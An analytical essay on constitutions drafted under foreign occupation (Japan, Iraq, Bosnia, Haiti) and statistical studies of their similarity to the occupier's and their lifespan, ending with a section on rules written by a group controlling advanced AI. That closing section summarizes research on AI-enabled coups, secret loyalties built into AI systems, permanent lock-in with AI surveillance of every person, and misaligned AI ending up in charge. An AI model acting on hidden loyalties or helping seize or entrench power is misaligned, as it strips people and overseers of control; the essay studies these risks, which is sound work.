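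The people who negotiate interim rules are unelected, so they need another source of legitimacy. They can gain it by including every major political force, telling the public what they are discussing and following agreed procedures. Iraq's Governing Council owed its position to the occupiers, worked in secret, and excluded Arab nationalists and the followers of the radical Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. The elected assembly should have corrected this, but the boycott and the electoral system kept most Sunni Arabs out of it. Arato claims only that a better method would have given democracy a somewhat better chance, not that it would have kept Iraq stable.

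His criticism is convincing for the first stage, where the occupiers chose the participants. Responsibility for the second stage is more widely shared, because Sunni leaders boycotted the election and insurgents threatened people who wanted to vote. It is also unclear whether more time would have produced an agreement. In UN interviews in late July 2005, nearly all the Sunni Arab respondents expected federalism to lead to either the division of Iraq or civil war.

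Those views eventually changed. In late 2011 the provincial councils of Salahaddin and Diyala voted to turn their provinces into autonomous regions, under the constitutional procedure that Sunni negotiators had opposed in 2005. By then Sunni Arabs had lived for several years under a Shia prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, who blocked both requests. The votes support Morrow's view that many Sunni Arabs could have come to accept federalism, although the change took six years rather than six months.

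### Feldman on equality and self-interest

Feldman (2006), in *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion*, describes a problem that MacArthur's staff hardly had to face. Modern occupiers say that people have a right to govern themselves and that everyone must have equal rights, but a majority may vote to keep some people unequal and resent any foreigner who objects. Iraqi women's groups, for example, wanted the constitution to protect a fairly secular 1959 family law, while the religious parties wanted families to follow the rules of their own sects. If the majority sided with the religious parties, an outsider could protect the women only by overruling it and breaking the promise of self-government.

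Feldman thinks that equality imposed by foreigners tends to become a formality, and that a constitution succeeds only when "local self-interest" supports it, because outside pressure is temporary by definition. In a longer article, which Tecimer summarizes in *Scholarship in “Plain English”*, Feldman argues that constitutional practices become custom when powerful people find that they benefit from them. Outside pressure can even backfire, as when an American official's statement that the constitution would not be Islamic helped those who wanted it to be more Islamic.

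In Feldman's argument, local self-interest tempts drafters to write unfair rules, but it also keeps a constitution in force after the foreigners leave, much as in the theory of self-enforcement. The argument is better at explaining why constitutions last than at showing that they should. An arrangement can suit every powerful group and still be bad for everyone else, as Bosnia's presidency rules are for its Roma and Jewish citizens.

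Tecimer also reports that Feldman discusses, with some doubt, a strategy of getting leaders to sign human rights treaties so that courts can later hold them to those commitments. This strategy depends on judges who are willing and able to rule against the government. In Bosnia, a foreign official had to enforce the constitution's promise that refugees would get their homes back.

### Good reasons without a popular author

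Harel and Shinar (2022) defend imposed constitutions in *Two concepts of constitutional legitimacy*. People may accept a constitution because it represents them, either by having their agreement or by expressing their nation's values. They may also accept it because they think it is just, wise or useful, whoever wrote it. After a national disaster, a text that does not reflect the people's existing values may even have an advantage, as Harel and Shinar suggest of West Germany in 1949. Over time the country may come to regard such a text as its own.

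Their argument is mainly about why people accept constitutions, and less about when they should. Still, it applies well to parts of the Japanese constitution. The women who defended the family article in 1954 did not need to care that an American had drafted it. But Bosnia is a poor example for their argument, because its constitution is unjust to some citizens, in addition to not having been written by the people.

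This defense also depends on who decides whether the reasons are good. The State Department presumably found its reasons for opening Haitian land to foreigners persuasive. If outside drafters may judge their own reasons, the defense covers almost any imposed clause. It is more convincing when people who are free to reject the clause later choose to keep it, which also gives the clause some of the consent it lacked.

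### Iraq under the constitution

By the end of 2025 Iraq had held six parliamentary elections under the constitution and had not amended it. Kfoury, in *The Struggle for Iraq's Constitution*, found that the committee promised to Sunni Arabs in 2005 had passed its one-year deadline without proposing any amendments. Morrow reports that there was still no agreement in October 2009.

Feldman's argument explains much of this record. The parties kept the elections and coalition governments that gave them ministries to share out. They ignored clauses that would have limited them, and never set up the upper house that the constitution provides for. They had also fought for the right to form regions, but nobody has created the Shia region in the south that Morrow thought was inevitable. Once Shia parties led the government in Baghdad, most of them had less reason to weaken it.

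The constitution did not bring peace. Tens of thousands of people died in the civil war of 2006 and 2007, and in 2014 the Islamic State, a Sunni jihadist group, captured about a third of the country. In 2019 security forces and militias killed hundreds of protesters, many of whom wanted to end the division of offices among ethnic and religious parties. *Iraq's Constitutional Moments and the Institutionalization of Ethno-sectarianism* says that the bargaining of 2005 set Iraq on an "undemocratic trajectory". The constitution cannot be the only cause of the violence, which began before the drafting, but its adoption despite the Sunni no vote gave the insurgents another grievance.

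The reason-based defense fits the interim constitution better than the permanent one. Outsiders had more influence over the interim text, which gave the central government more power and Islam a smaller role. Morrow finds that Iraqis followed its timetable for elections but carried out none of its substantive provisions, which suggests that sound content was not enough. The Kurds kept their own forces and control of their oil, and the human rights clauses existed in name only.

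The permanent constitution allows Iraqis to follow their own religion or sect in family matters, with the details left to a later law. Women's groups campaigned against this provision in 2005. In January 2025 parliament amended the 1959 family law so that couples could choose a Shia religious code instead. After protests, legislators kept the existing limits on the age of marriage.

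## The wider record: how occupation constitutions resemble the occupier's and how long they last

In 2008, Elkins and colleagues studied whether occupiers usually copy their own institutions into other countries' constitutions and whether those constitutions usually fail, which a handful of cases cannot show. They used data on independent countries since 1816. They searched a database of military disputes between states for those that might have involved an occupation, and read accounts of each of the roughly 1,600 they picked out. They found 107 occupations in 59 countries.

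Only 26 of the 107 occupations led to a new constitution during the occupation or within three years of its end. Some led to several, so there were 42 constitutions in total, 30 during occupations and 12 in the years just after. The Soviet occupation of Afghanistan accounts for five.

Russia (including the Soviet Union) was the main occupier in 14 of the 42 cases, the United States in nine and France in eight. These powers head the list mostly because they occupied so many countries. About 33 percent of Russian occupations, 28 percent of American ones and 22 percent of French ones produced a constitution, compared with 24 percent of all occupations. These percentages, which come from Elkins and colleagues, only weakly support their conclusion that writing constitutions is a strategy of particular powers.

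Three-quarters of occupations produced no constitution. The researchers could not tell whether those occupiers were indifferent to local politics or deferred to local wishes. Some may have got what they wanted from a treaty.

The count excludes colonies, partial occupations and countries that the United Nations administered. Cuba does not appear, presumably because it was a Spanish colony until the war of 1898. West Germany was probably left out because it was a new state, and Bosnia because no foreign army controlled it when its constitution took effect. Of the main cases in the earlier sections, only Haiti, Japan and Iraq are in the table.

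### Comparing lists of rights

Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 rights to find out how far occupiers copied their own constitutions. They recorded only whether each constitution contains a right in some form, so a ban on the death penalty with a wartime exception counts the same as a total ban.

They describe their measure as Pearson's phi, a correlation for yes-or-no items. Suppose there are only ten rights, and an occupier's constitution and an occupied country's constitution compare like this:

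| | Occupied country has the right | Occupied country lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Occupier has the right** | a = 4 | b = 2 |
| **Occupier lacks it** | c = 1 | d = 3 |

The formula is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The top line is 4 × 3 − 2 × 1, or 10. The bottom line is the square root of 6 × 4 × 5 × 5, or about 24.5, so phi is about 0.41. Phi would be 1 if both constitutions contained the same rights, and −1 if each contained only the rights the other lacked. It is near 0 when knowing which rights are in one constitution does not help you guess which are in the other.

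The researchers could compare 33 of the 42 occupation constitutions with the main occupier's. The average similarity score was −0.28, compared with −0.35 for all pairs of constitutions in force at the same time (standard deviation 0.15). Occupation constitutions were therefore about half a standard deviation closer to the occupier's than the average pair was to each other.

### Why the scores cannot be what they seem

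An average phi of −0.35 is mathematically impossible for a large group of constitutions. If constitution A is the exact opposite of both B and C, then B and C must be identical, so the members of a large group can't all be strongly unlike one another. Among 63 constitutions in force at the same time, the average phi can't fall below −1/62, or about −0.02.

An earlier draft by Elkins and colleagues suggests that the scores are the share of rights on which two constitutions agree, minus one. In the text, the American and Iraqi constitutions score −0.62. In a table, they agree on 0.38 of the rights, and 0.38 minus 1 is −0.62. On that scale, the invented pair above, which agrees on seven rights out of ten, would score −0.30.

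If this is right, the finding still holds in a simpler form. The constitutions of occupier and occupied matched on about 72 percent of the 92 rights, compared with about 65 percent for constitutions in general, a difference of six or seven rights.

The averages also depend on which texts the researchers compared. The draft's mean of −0.48 covers all pairs in the sample, including pairs that were never in force at the same time. Rankings are safer because they don't depend on where the scale starts. For example, moving the starting point wouldn't change the order in which other constitutions resemble Japan's.

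### Japan's old constitution and Iraq's neighbors

Of the 63 constitutions in the sample that were in force in 1946, the Meiji Constitution was the most similar to the Japanese constitution that replaced it, and the American constitution ranked sixth. Elkins and colleagues interpret this to mean that a local tradition persisted, "together with a heavy dose of guest-writing".

The ranking makes the differences look larger than they are. In the draft's figures, the new constitution agreed with the Meiji text on 60 percent of the rights and with the American one on 52 percent. Egypt's constitution of 1923 and Paraguay's of 1940 both scored 49 percent, only about three rights behind the American one, and nobody thinks Egyptians or Paraguayans helped write Japan's. The American constitution's high rank is consistent with the drafting papers, but on its own it would prove very little.

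The way rights are measured also makes the Meiji Constitution's first place less surprising. That constitution promised freedom of speech and several other rights "within the limits of law", so an ordinary law could take most of them away. The 1946 text dropped that condition, but a yes-or-no measure scores a right the same whether or not parliament can cancel it. The 92 rights also leave out the emperor's powers, where the Americans made their largest change.

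The American constitution ranked 176th out of 191 in similarity to Iraq's 2005 constitution. Fourteen of the 20 most similar texts came from Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia, and in the draft the top three were those of Benin, Bahrain and Niger. Elkins and colleagues contrast this with the popular view that outsiders imposed Iraq's constitution.

Similarity to the American constitution is a poor test of American influence by 2005, though, because that constitution is old and most newer ones look different. *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, a short essay Elkins wrote with the same two co-authors later in 2008, reports that France's 1791 constitution matched the American one on 72 percent of topics, while its 1958 constitution matched on 58 percent. Even if American officials had written all of Iraq's 2005 constitution, they would probably have borrowed from recent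 models, as Beate Sirota did in Tokyo.

### A second test

A broader test in the essay covers 112 topics that constitutions often deal with, from how the executive is chosen to the national motto. The score is the percentage of topics that both texts include or both leave out. It doesn't measure whether they handle a topic the same way.

Across 29 pairs of occupier and occupied country, the two constitutions matched on an average of 75 percent of topics, compared with 70 percent for pairs of countries with no occupation between them. The closest pair was Italy and Albania, at 88 percent, after Italy invaded Albania in 1939. The United States and Afghanistan were the furthest apart, at 58 percent. Poland's 1952 constitution matched the Soviet Union's on 82 percent of topics, but Afghanistan's 1987 constitution matched on only 67 percent.

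Occupiers are mostly great powers, and other countries might copy a great power's constitution without being occupied. To check for this, Elkins compared the same occupiers' constitutions with those of countries they had not occupied. The average was again 70 percent, so the extra five points seem to be associated with occupation, or with something else that occupied countries share.

The country's own past had a larger effect. New constitutions normally match the previous one on 81 percent of topics, and those written under occupation matched it on 80 percent. The Dominican Republic's 1924 constitution, from the end of an American occupation, matched the 1908 one on 97 percent. But the Meiji Constitution, which was the closest text to Japan's postwar constitution on the 92 rights, was only the eighth closest when compared by topic, so the ranking depends on what the researchers choose to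 count.

### Copied rights and useful clauses

Neither a constitution's resemblance to the occupier's nor how long it lasts can show whose interest a clause served. Colonel Rowell wanted Japan's constitution to guarantee speedy trials and the right to a lawyer. Both rights are in the American Bill of Rights, so they make the two constitutions look more alike, but they benefited Japanese suspects.

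The clauses that served occupiers best often have no counterpart in the occupier's own constitution. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and the Platt Amendment let the United States send troops to Cuba to restore order, but the US Constitution contains no similar provisions. Such clauses would leave the similarity score unchanged or lower it.

Another weakness of the topic test is that it counts constitutions as matching on a topic even when their provisions are opposed. Haiti's earlier constitutions barred foreigners from owning land, while the 1918 constitution allowed it. If foreign land ownership were one of the 112 topics, they would count as a match. The researchers had no data on the 1918 text, however, so their second test omits one of the clearest cases of a constitution that an occupier wrote for its own benefit.

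Elkins recognizes the problem and suggests that occupiers may leave a country's basic structure alone and change one critical provision, such as Article 9 or the Haitian land clause. This could be a sensible strategy, since a short list of demands is easier to defend than a whole imported system. It fits the cases in earlier sections well, where American, British and French officials all pressed hard for a few clauses and gave way on many others. Occupation constitutions can therefore resemble the occupier's only slightly on average even when the occupier has a strong interest in what they say.

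### Thirteen years against seventeen

Elkins and colleagues put the life expectancy of an occupation constitution at about 13 years, compared with about 17 for all constitutions. The estimates allow for texts that were still in force when the data ended in 2005. In the essay, Elkins gives a life expectancy of only five years, excluding the years of occupation.

A few long-lived texts pull the average up. Among the 42 in the table, Paraguay's constitution of 1870 lasted 70 years and Japan's had reached 59, but half lasted seven years or less. (The draft gives a median of four years, which doesn't match the lifespans in its own table, and a median of nine for all constitutions.)

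The researchers also report that half of the constitutions that outlived an occupation ended within two years of its end. This is their most direct evidence that such constitutions depend on foreign troops, but it rests on very few cases. According to the table's dates, nine constitutions adopted before an occupation's final year outlived the occupation, and five of those ended within two years. One was Mexico's imperial constitution of 1865, which fell with Maximilian, the emperor France had installed, soon after the French army left. If we add constitutions adopted in an occupation's final year, the count becomes six out of 15, and one of the six is Iraq's interim constitution, which was meant to be temporary.

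Fourteen of the 42 occupation constitutions ended before the occupation did or in the same year. Afghanistan went through three under Soviet occupation, and Haiti replaced its 1918 constitution in 1932, while the US Marines were still there. These cases lower the average lifespan, but the loss of a foreign guarantor can't explain most of them.

### Constitutions by the occupier's enemies

The three-year window is meant to include texts that the occupier still influenced after it left, but it also includes constitutions written by people who had fought the occupier. The table pairs France's 1946 constitution with Germany, though parties that had led the resistance to the Germans dominated the assembly that wrote it. Communist partisans wrote Albania's 1946 constitution, which is also paired with Germany. The 1867 entry for Mexico is even stranger, because Benito Juárez's republicans had just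 shot Maximilian and gone back to their own constitution of 1857.

Turkey's constitution of 1924 belongs with these, since Turkish nationalists adopted it after the Allied troops had gone. The table gives 1945 instead of 1923 as the end of the occupation, and so counts the constitution as written under occupation. It also wrongly lists Bolivia as the main occupier of Paraguay in the 1870s, when the army there was Brazilian, and France as the main occupier of Italy in the Second World War, when the British and Americans ran the military government. Such errors could also affect the similarity scores by pairing a constitution with the wrong foreign model.

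The four constitutions written by the occupier's enemies lasted 32 years on average, much longer than the rest. Without them, the simple average in the table falls from about 15 years to between 13 and 14. Then adding West Germany and Bosnia, using their ages in 2005, would raise it to between 14 and 15. These doubtful cases hardly change the average, though they matter a good deal for interpreting individual entries.

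### Two reasons to expect an early death

Elkins and colleagues offer two explanations for the short lives: citizens leave enforcement to the occupier, and they neither know nor respect the text.

An example with invented numbers shows how a foreign enforcer can discourage protest. Suppose each person who joins a protest gains 10 if it stops a violation and loses 30 if it fails, while anyone who stays home gains and loses nothing. A person will join only if the chance of success is above 75 percent, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. If people think the foreigners will probably deal with the violation anyway, a successful protest is worth less to them. If its value falls from 10 to 2, they will join only if the chance of success is above about 94 percent.

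Once the occupier leaves, protest becomes useful again, but people are no longer in the habit of protesting. A leader who knows this has less reason to obey the constitution. Elkins and colleagues call the result "a culture of acquiescence". People may also not respect the constitution, because its limits on government can differ from the ones they already believed in.

Both explanations are plausible, but the lifespans don't test them, because a constitution's short life could result from public apathy, a coup, a lost war or a new occupier. Japan's constitution seems to have avoided both problems, but it is one case.

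*The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* argues that the division between imposed and unimposed constitutions is a false dichotomy, and that whether a democratic constitution lasts depends on widespread popular support rather than the support of governing elites. On this view, where the people really hold power, they will sooner or later change or reject a text they don't support.

The criticism of the category is fair, because Elkins and colleagues have to sort each text in their dataset into one of two categories, even though they say in a footnote that outside influence is probably a matter of degree. The claim about popular support is harder to accept as a general rule, because it applies only where people can act on their views. In Bosnia, a few legislators from one group can block a change that most citizens might want.

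### Unstable constitutions or unstable countries

Many occupied countries have just lost a war, and some had gone through several constitutions before they were occupied. Haiti, for example, had 16 before the American one. An occupation constitution may therefore be short-lived because of the country's existing troubles rather than because of who wrote it.

The best test of this is *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), by the same researchers, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. It estimates the yearly risk that a constitution will end, using 571 replacements in 185 countries, and takes account of wars, coups, ethnic divisions, wealth, the level of democracy and features of the text. A ratio above 1 means that a factor raises the risk.

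For constitutions written during an occupation or within two years of one, the ratio was 1.04, with a standard error of 0.27, which is not a detectable effect. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7, so occupation might lower the risk by as much as 40 percent or raise it by as much as 70 percent. Other factors had much clearer effects. Defeat in war raised the risk by about half, and a coup more than doubled it. The risk in an extremely divided country was nearly twice that in an ethnically uniform one.

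This is a serious problem for the claim that occupation itself shortens a constitution's life. According to a footnote in the 2008 study, the general patterns "do not change substantially" in fuller models, but the fuller model gives little support for that on this point. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) later extended the approach to geography, diversity and historical legacies, causes that can also long predate any occupation.

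The model may, however, understate the harm that occupiers do, because it treats coups as a separate cause. If people don't defend a foreign-made constitution, officers may find a coup easier, and the model leaves out that part of the effect. With only 42 occupation constitutions, the data also can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The same model provides some evidence on how drafters could do better. Approval by voters or an elected convention was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies. This fits the case of Haiti, where a 99 percent vote under military rule gave the constitution little protection. Constitutions that were easy to amend also lasted much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a text with flexible amendment rules has a 70 percent chance of reaching its fiftieth year, against 13 percent for one with rigid rules.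 *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a 2009 book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, also concludes that good design can substantially lower a constitution's risk of failing, even though only half of all constitutions last more than 19 years.

An outside drafter who wants a clause to be permanent can make it hard to amend. This protects the clause from ordinary politics but may encourage a frustrated government to throw out the whole constitution. That does not always happen, as Japan and Bosnia have kept rigid constitutions for a long time.

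### Kabul and Baghdad since 2005

Six of the 42 constitutions were still in force when the data ended in 2005: those of Afghanistan, Austria, Iraq, Italy, Japan and Laos. Only Afghanistan's has fallen since. An Afghan assembly adopted it in January 2004, more than two years after the American invasion. It lasted about 17 years, longer than the study would have predicted, until the Taliban took Kabul on August 15, 2021. The last American soldiers left two weeks later.

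Afghanistan closely fits the account of a constitution that relied on foreign enforcement. Its army largely stopped fighting as American support was ending, and few people came out to defend the government. But the Taliban had fought against the constitution from the start, so one written entirely by Afghans might also have collapsed.

Elkins and colleagues thought in 2008 that Iraq's constitution had "dim prospects". It is now 21 years old and stayed in force after American troops withdrew in 2011, although some returned in 2014 to help fight the Islamic State.

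## What would differ if the outside drafter controlled advanced AI

Every outside drafter in the earlier cases needed other people's help, and most eventually left. Suppose instead that a company, a government or a small group (the "controller") holds a decisive lead in AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and writes rules that everyone else must live under. Nobody had this power in December 2026, but several researchers think the first group to build such AI might acquire it.

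### From a lead in AI to power over others

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one route in its work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any job as well and as cheaply as a person. The first project to build it would have to choose the principles its systems follow. AI companies already write down such principles for their models, and some call the documents constitutions, though they guide a product's behavior and don't create offices of state. By default, the project's governing board would decide what its document meant and could change it.

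If AGI then sped up AI research enough, the project might soon have systems far beyond anyone else's. Forethought thinks the project could perhaps build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. Researchers call this a decisive strategic advantage. The principles the board had chosen for its systems would in effect be law for everyone.

Forethought considers a rapid speed-up fairly likely, but says the outcome depends on its speed, its duration and how much of it happens inside one project. A private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more doubtful about a decisive advantage. To gain one, a country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level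 it could accept, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

Taking over a single country wouldn't require overcoming other countries' nuclear weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. Leaders might replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to them, someone might build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable models. Control of one country is therefore easier to imagine than control of the world, though nobody has a reliable probability for either.

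### How long the rules could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that with AGI, an institution that dominated the world could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. The paper covers what would be feasible, not what is likely.

An institution with advanced AI could preserve its goals exactly by storing many copies of them in different places and correcting any errors. It could store whole artificial minds as well as texts, and those minds could judge situations that the founders never imagined.

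The institution would then need AI systems that keep to those goals. A system's values might gradually change as it learns about the world, so the institution could often reset it to a tested state and have other systems supervise it. For an important decision, the institution could run several fresh copies of the original judge, brief each one differently and compare their answers.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. AI could do all its essential work, so a strike or a mutiny would not hurt it. If necessary, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. By the paper's estimate, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and the price was likely to fall.

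Finnveden and colleagues think the first and third steps are solid but are less sure of the second. Nobody yet knows how to give AI goals that reliably match its makers' intentions. If that problem remains unsolved, the AI may end up in charge, and then no human group would write the rules. An institution would matter even if it lasted far less than a million years. One that lasted a century would outlive nearly all constitutions written under occupation.

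The claims about AI in the comparison below come from the named works. The judgments about self-dealing are inferences from the occupation cases, and nobody can test them yet.

### A drafter that stays

Occupiers usually want to leave soon and be credited with success. In Bosnia and Iraq, this led to deadlines that made the constitutions worse. An outside drafter that controlled advanced AI and never planned to leave would not have this reason to hurry. It could try a rule for ten years and then replace it.

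But a drafter that stays also gains more from a clause that favors it. Suppose the clause is worth 1 to the drafter each year it lasts and has the same chance of ending every year. If that chance is one in 13, which matches the average life of an occupation constitution, the clause is worth 13 on average. If the chance is one in 1,000, it is worth 1,000. The drafter then has much more reason to insist on the clause, and everyone else loses more by giving in. On balance, a drafter that stays is probably more likely to write rules in its own favor, though it will write them less hastily.

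### Doing without local help

MacArthur needed Japanese ministers to run Japan, the mediators at Dayton needed wartime leaders to sign, and Bremer could not overrule an Iraqi cleric who had no army. So they all had to make concessions. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even dictators have depended on people who could refuse an order, and that AI able to replace those people would remove that check.

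*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, gives an older example of the same kind of dependence. After 1688, English kings had good reason to keep their side of the settlement because the Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes and loans. A controller whose AI systems did most of the country's work would not need anyone's consent to raise money.

An outside drafter's control of advanced AI would also change what makes a constitution self-enforcing. If the drafter is the only group able to overturn the rules, the rules don't have to satisfy anyone else.

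Needing local help has also led outside drafters to make bad concessions. Bosnia's wartime leaders got guaranteed seats, and Japanese officials narrowed the rights of foreigners. A drafter that controlled advanced AI could refuse such demands, so it would resist local self-interest better than any occupier has. But without the need for local help, it would also lose the strongest check on its own interests, which is the more serious change.

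The change would be gradual. Making advanced chips currently requires equipment and skills from several countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a leading AI project also needs its engineers. These people and governments could still bargain until AI and robots could do the work.

### Rivals before and after

West German drafters benefited from disagreement among the three occupying powers. An outside drafter with a decisive advantage from AI would have no equals to overrule it, but rivals might act before it gained that advantage. Patell and Guest warn that governments that expect the United States to threaten their survival might attack before it can, even at the risk of nuclear war.

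The United States would therefore have reason to promise restraint, but Patell and Guest explain why others might not believe it. Countries normally keep promises because breaking them would do harm, for example to their reputation or future trade. A country that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about that harm. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders promise sincerely but may later be changed by power or replaced. Rivals would need less reassurance if they doubted that the United States could gain such power, or expected that power to be temporary.

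Rivals would do most to restrain self-dealing before the controller of advanced AI had won, because it would still have something to fear from them. They could also make it careless, much as MacArthur hurried because the Far Eastern Commission was about to meet. If no one ever gained a decisive lead, the controller would be in much the same position as the Allied governments of the 1940s, which were strong but had to deal with other powers.

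### Living under its own rules

A group that controlled advanced AI would be closer to local politics than American officials in Tokyo were. Its members would own companies, hold offices and compete with other people under the rules they had written. They would have the motives that Elster finds in local politicians, as well as more power than any occupying general had.

Controlling advanced AI could in one respect make outside powers better drafters, because they would suffer if the constitution failed. But George Mason's argument that even selfish delegates should protect the poor depends on not knowing whose descendants will be poor. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) similarly notes that a homeowner can buy insurance only before lightning strikes the house. As long as nobody knows who will lead in AI, each side has reason to accept limits on the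 winner. A drafter that has already won, and can use AI to protect its position for generations, has little reason left to insure itself.

The outside drafter would therefore care mainly about whether the rules served its own interests. Of the five differences, this one most weakens the comparison with Rousseau's foreign legislator.

### Clauses that keep their first meaning

Cuba and the United States canceled the Platt Amendment, West Germany rewrote the tax rules that the Allies had wanted, and Japanese governments gradually reinterpreted Article 9 to allow an army. AI could prevent countries from escaping an outside drafter's terms in these ways. If an AI judge built in 1946 had learned the drafters' views, it could have applied them in 1950 to decide whether Japan's police reserve could have tanks.

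An AI's answer about what Article 9 meant would have depended on whose views it had been given. MacArthur, Prime Minister Shidehara and the Diet committee that changed the clause may all have understood it differently. Choosing which understanding to store would be part of the drafting, though probably few people would notice it.

Enforcement by AI might also be less even-handed than it sounds. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law, and thinks they could make legal doctrine "increasingly centralized and brittle" as well as malleable. It could be both if one group could retrain the AI judge, because that group could change how the rules were applied while everyone else remained strictly bound by them. Occupiers could never keep such control for long, because local courts and politicians took over the constitution once the occupation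 ended.

The same technology could instead hold the controller to a fair promise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, so that each could trust the others' promises. But the groups would have to do this while each could still refuse, and no one could keep the ability to alter the system alone. Without those conditions, permanent enforcement makes self-dealing more attractive.

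### The case for the controller as drafter

The controller would still have some advantages over earlier drafters. It would not need to please voters, party members or the people who fund an army. It could spend years on a draft and use AI to look for loopholes, compare thousands of past constitutions and predict how each group would respond. It could also override entrenched privilege, as American officials did on behalf of Japanese women and the High Representative did on behalf of Bosnians whose homes others had taken.

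The controller might also have less need to be greedy. If AI made the world very rich, the controller could give everyone a comfortable life while giving up little. A lasting settlement could also protect good things. Finnveden and colleagues note that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to stop someone else from imposing bad values forever.

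But if a drafter has no electorate, nobody can remove it when it is wrong. *The Enlightened Absolutists* compares today's AI companies to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who favored religious tolerance and abolished torture. No institution bound his successors to his values. The essay calls Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models thoughtful, but points out that the company writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will.

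AI advice would not necessarily be neutral. According to an August 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, frontier developers design their systems according to the preferences and expertise of "a handful of employees". A controller that asked its own AI for a fair constitution might get back its own opinions with better arguments. Even a very good draft would not settle who had the right to enact it, just as Rousseau's legislator could draft laws but had no right to enact them. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) makes the same point about simulated assemblies of AI agents, which can imitate the founding of a legal order but have no democratic mandate.

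*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept law because they can see it as their own, made and revised by institutions that represent them. Japan is a partial exception because many people there came to value a constitution that foreigners had drafted, though they were also free to change it after 1952. The case for an outside drafter that controls advanced AI is therefore strongest if it writes temporary rules and then gives up the power to keep them in place. Forethought recommends something close to this, arguing that people would design lasting institutions much better after more thought and with AI's help.

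### Sharing the pen

The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under it, nine founding countries would build AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. But changing the fundamental principles the project's AI follows would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight.

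Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Forethought opposes one vote per person because a country might take control by rapidly increasing its population after AGI, perhaps with digital citizens. It also opposes one vote per country, which would give small states far more power per person than large ones.

The United States could also block any change to those principles, since the other members would have only 48 percent of the vote. If the first version favored Americans, it could not be made fairer without their consent. Bosnia's leaders can likewise block changes to the clauses that favor them. Forethought admits that its list of founders is unjust to most of the world's people but thinks a wider group may not be feasible.

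To stop the United States from taking over, the project would encrypt its models and give each founding country part of the key. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the data centers. Both safeguards depend on engineering. The chips must prevent anyone from copying a model while it is unlocked for use. Half the computing would be in the United States, where soldiers might reach a shutdown switch before anyone used it. The partners would also have to be willing to turn off a system their own economies relied on.

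The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) instead calls for civil society to build an alternative, because "only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful". This is Rousseau's argument for an outsider again. It addresses the drafter's motives, but an independent founder without control of chips or models would have to persuade the powerful to obey, or offer a service good enough to draw people away from them.

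*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes starting more modestly, with an outside board of five to seven people that could delay a company's release of a model by 90 days, or at least warn the public. The company must not be able to dismiss the board or rewrite its contract, and courts must be strong enough to enforce the contract. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. This arrangement is closer to a power to warn the public than to a power to delay a release.

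### Expiry dates

Forethought's draft treaty is temporary and would require its members to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. It is modeled on Intelsat, an international satellite organization that began under an interim agreement in 1964 and got a permanent one in 1973. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a narrower use of expiry dates, under which AI systems' authority to make decisions would lapse unless renewed.

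The Allies kept their promise to review their reserved powers in West Germany, but by the time they gave up most of those powers, they also wanted German soldiers. A controller of advanced AI might want nothing from anyone when its term ended. An expiry date would therefore bind it only if it automatically lost something on that day, such as the ability to run its most capable models. Patell and Guest include automatic degradation among their more speculative ideas, which depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet. The treaty would also need a fallback in case talks failed, because if the temporary rules continued, whoever benefited from them could make the talks fail.

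### Approval by the people who must obey

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* supports "public constitutional AI", under which legislatures or agencies would adopt the principles that important AI systems follow. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that people help write an AI model's principles and keep revising them. Either process would need the final say, because its results would be only advisory if a company could ignore them.

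In the United States, the First Amendment is also an obstacle to the government writing AI constitutions. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes an expansive federal effort to dictate the values in AI models, and argues that regulating the contents of AI constitutions conflicts with the amendment's protection of free speech. That protection keeps a government from becoming the sole author, but it also makes it harder for an elected legislature to take over the writing from companies.

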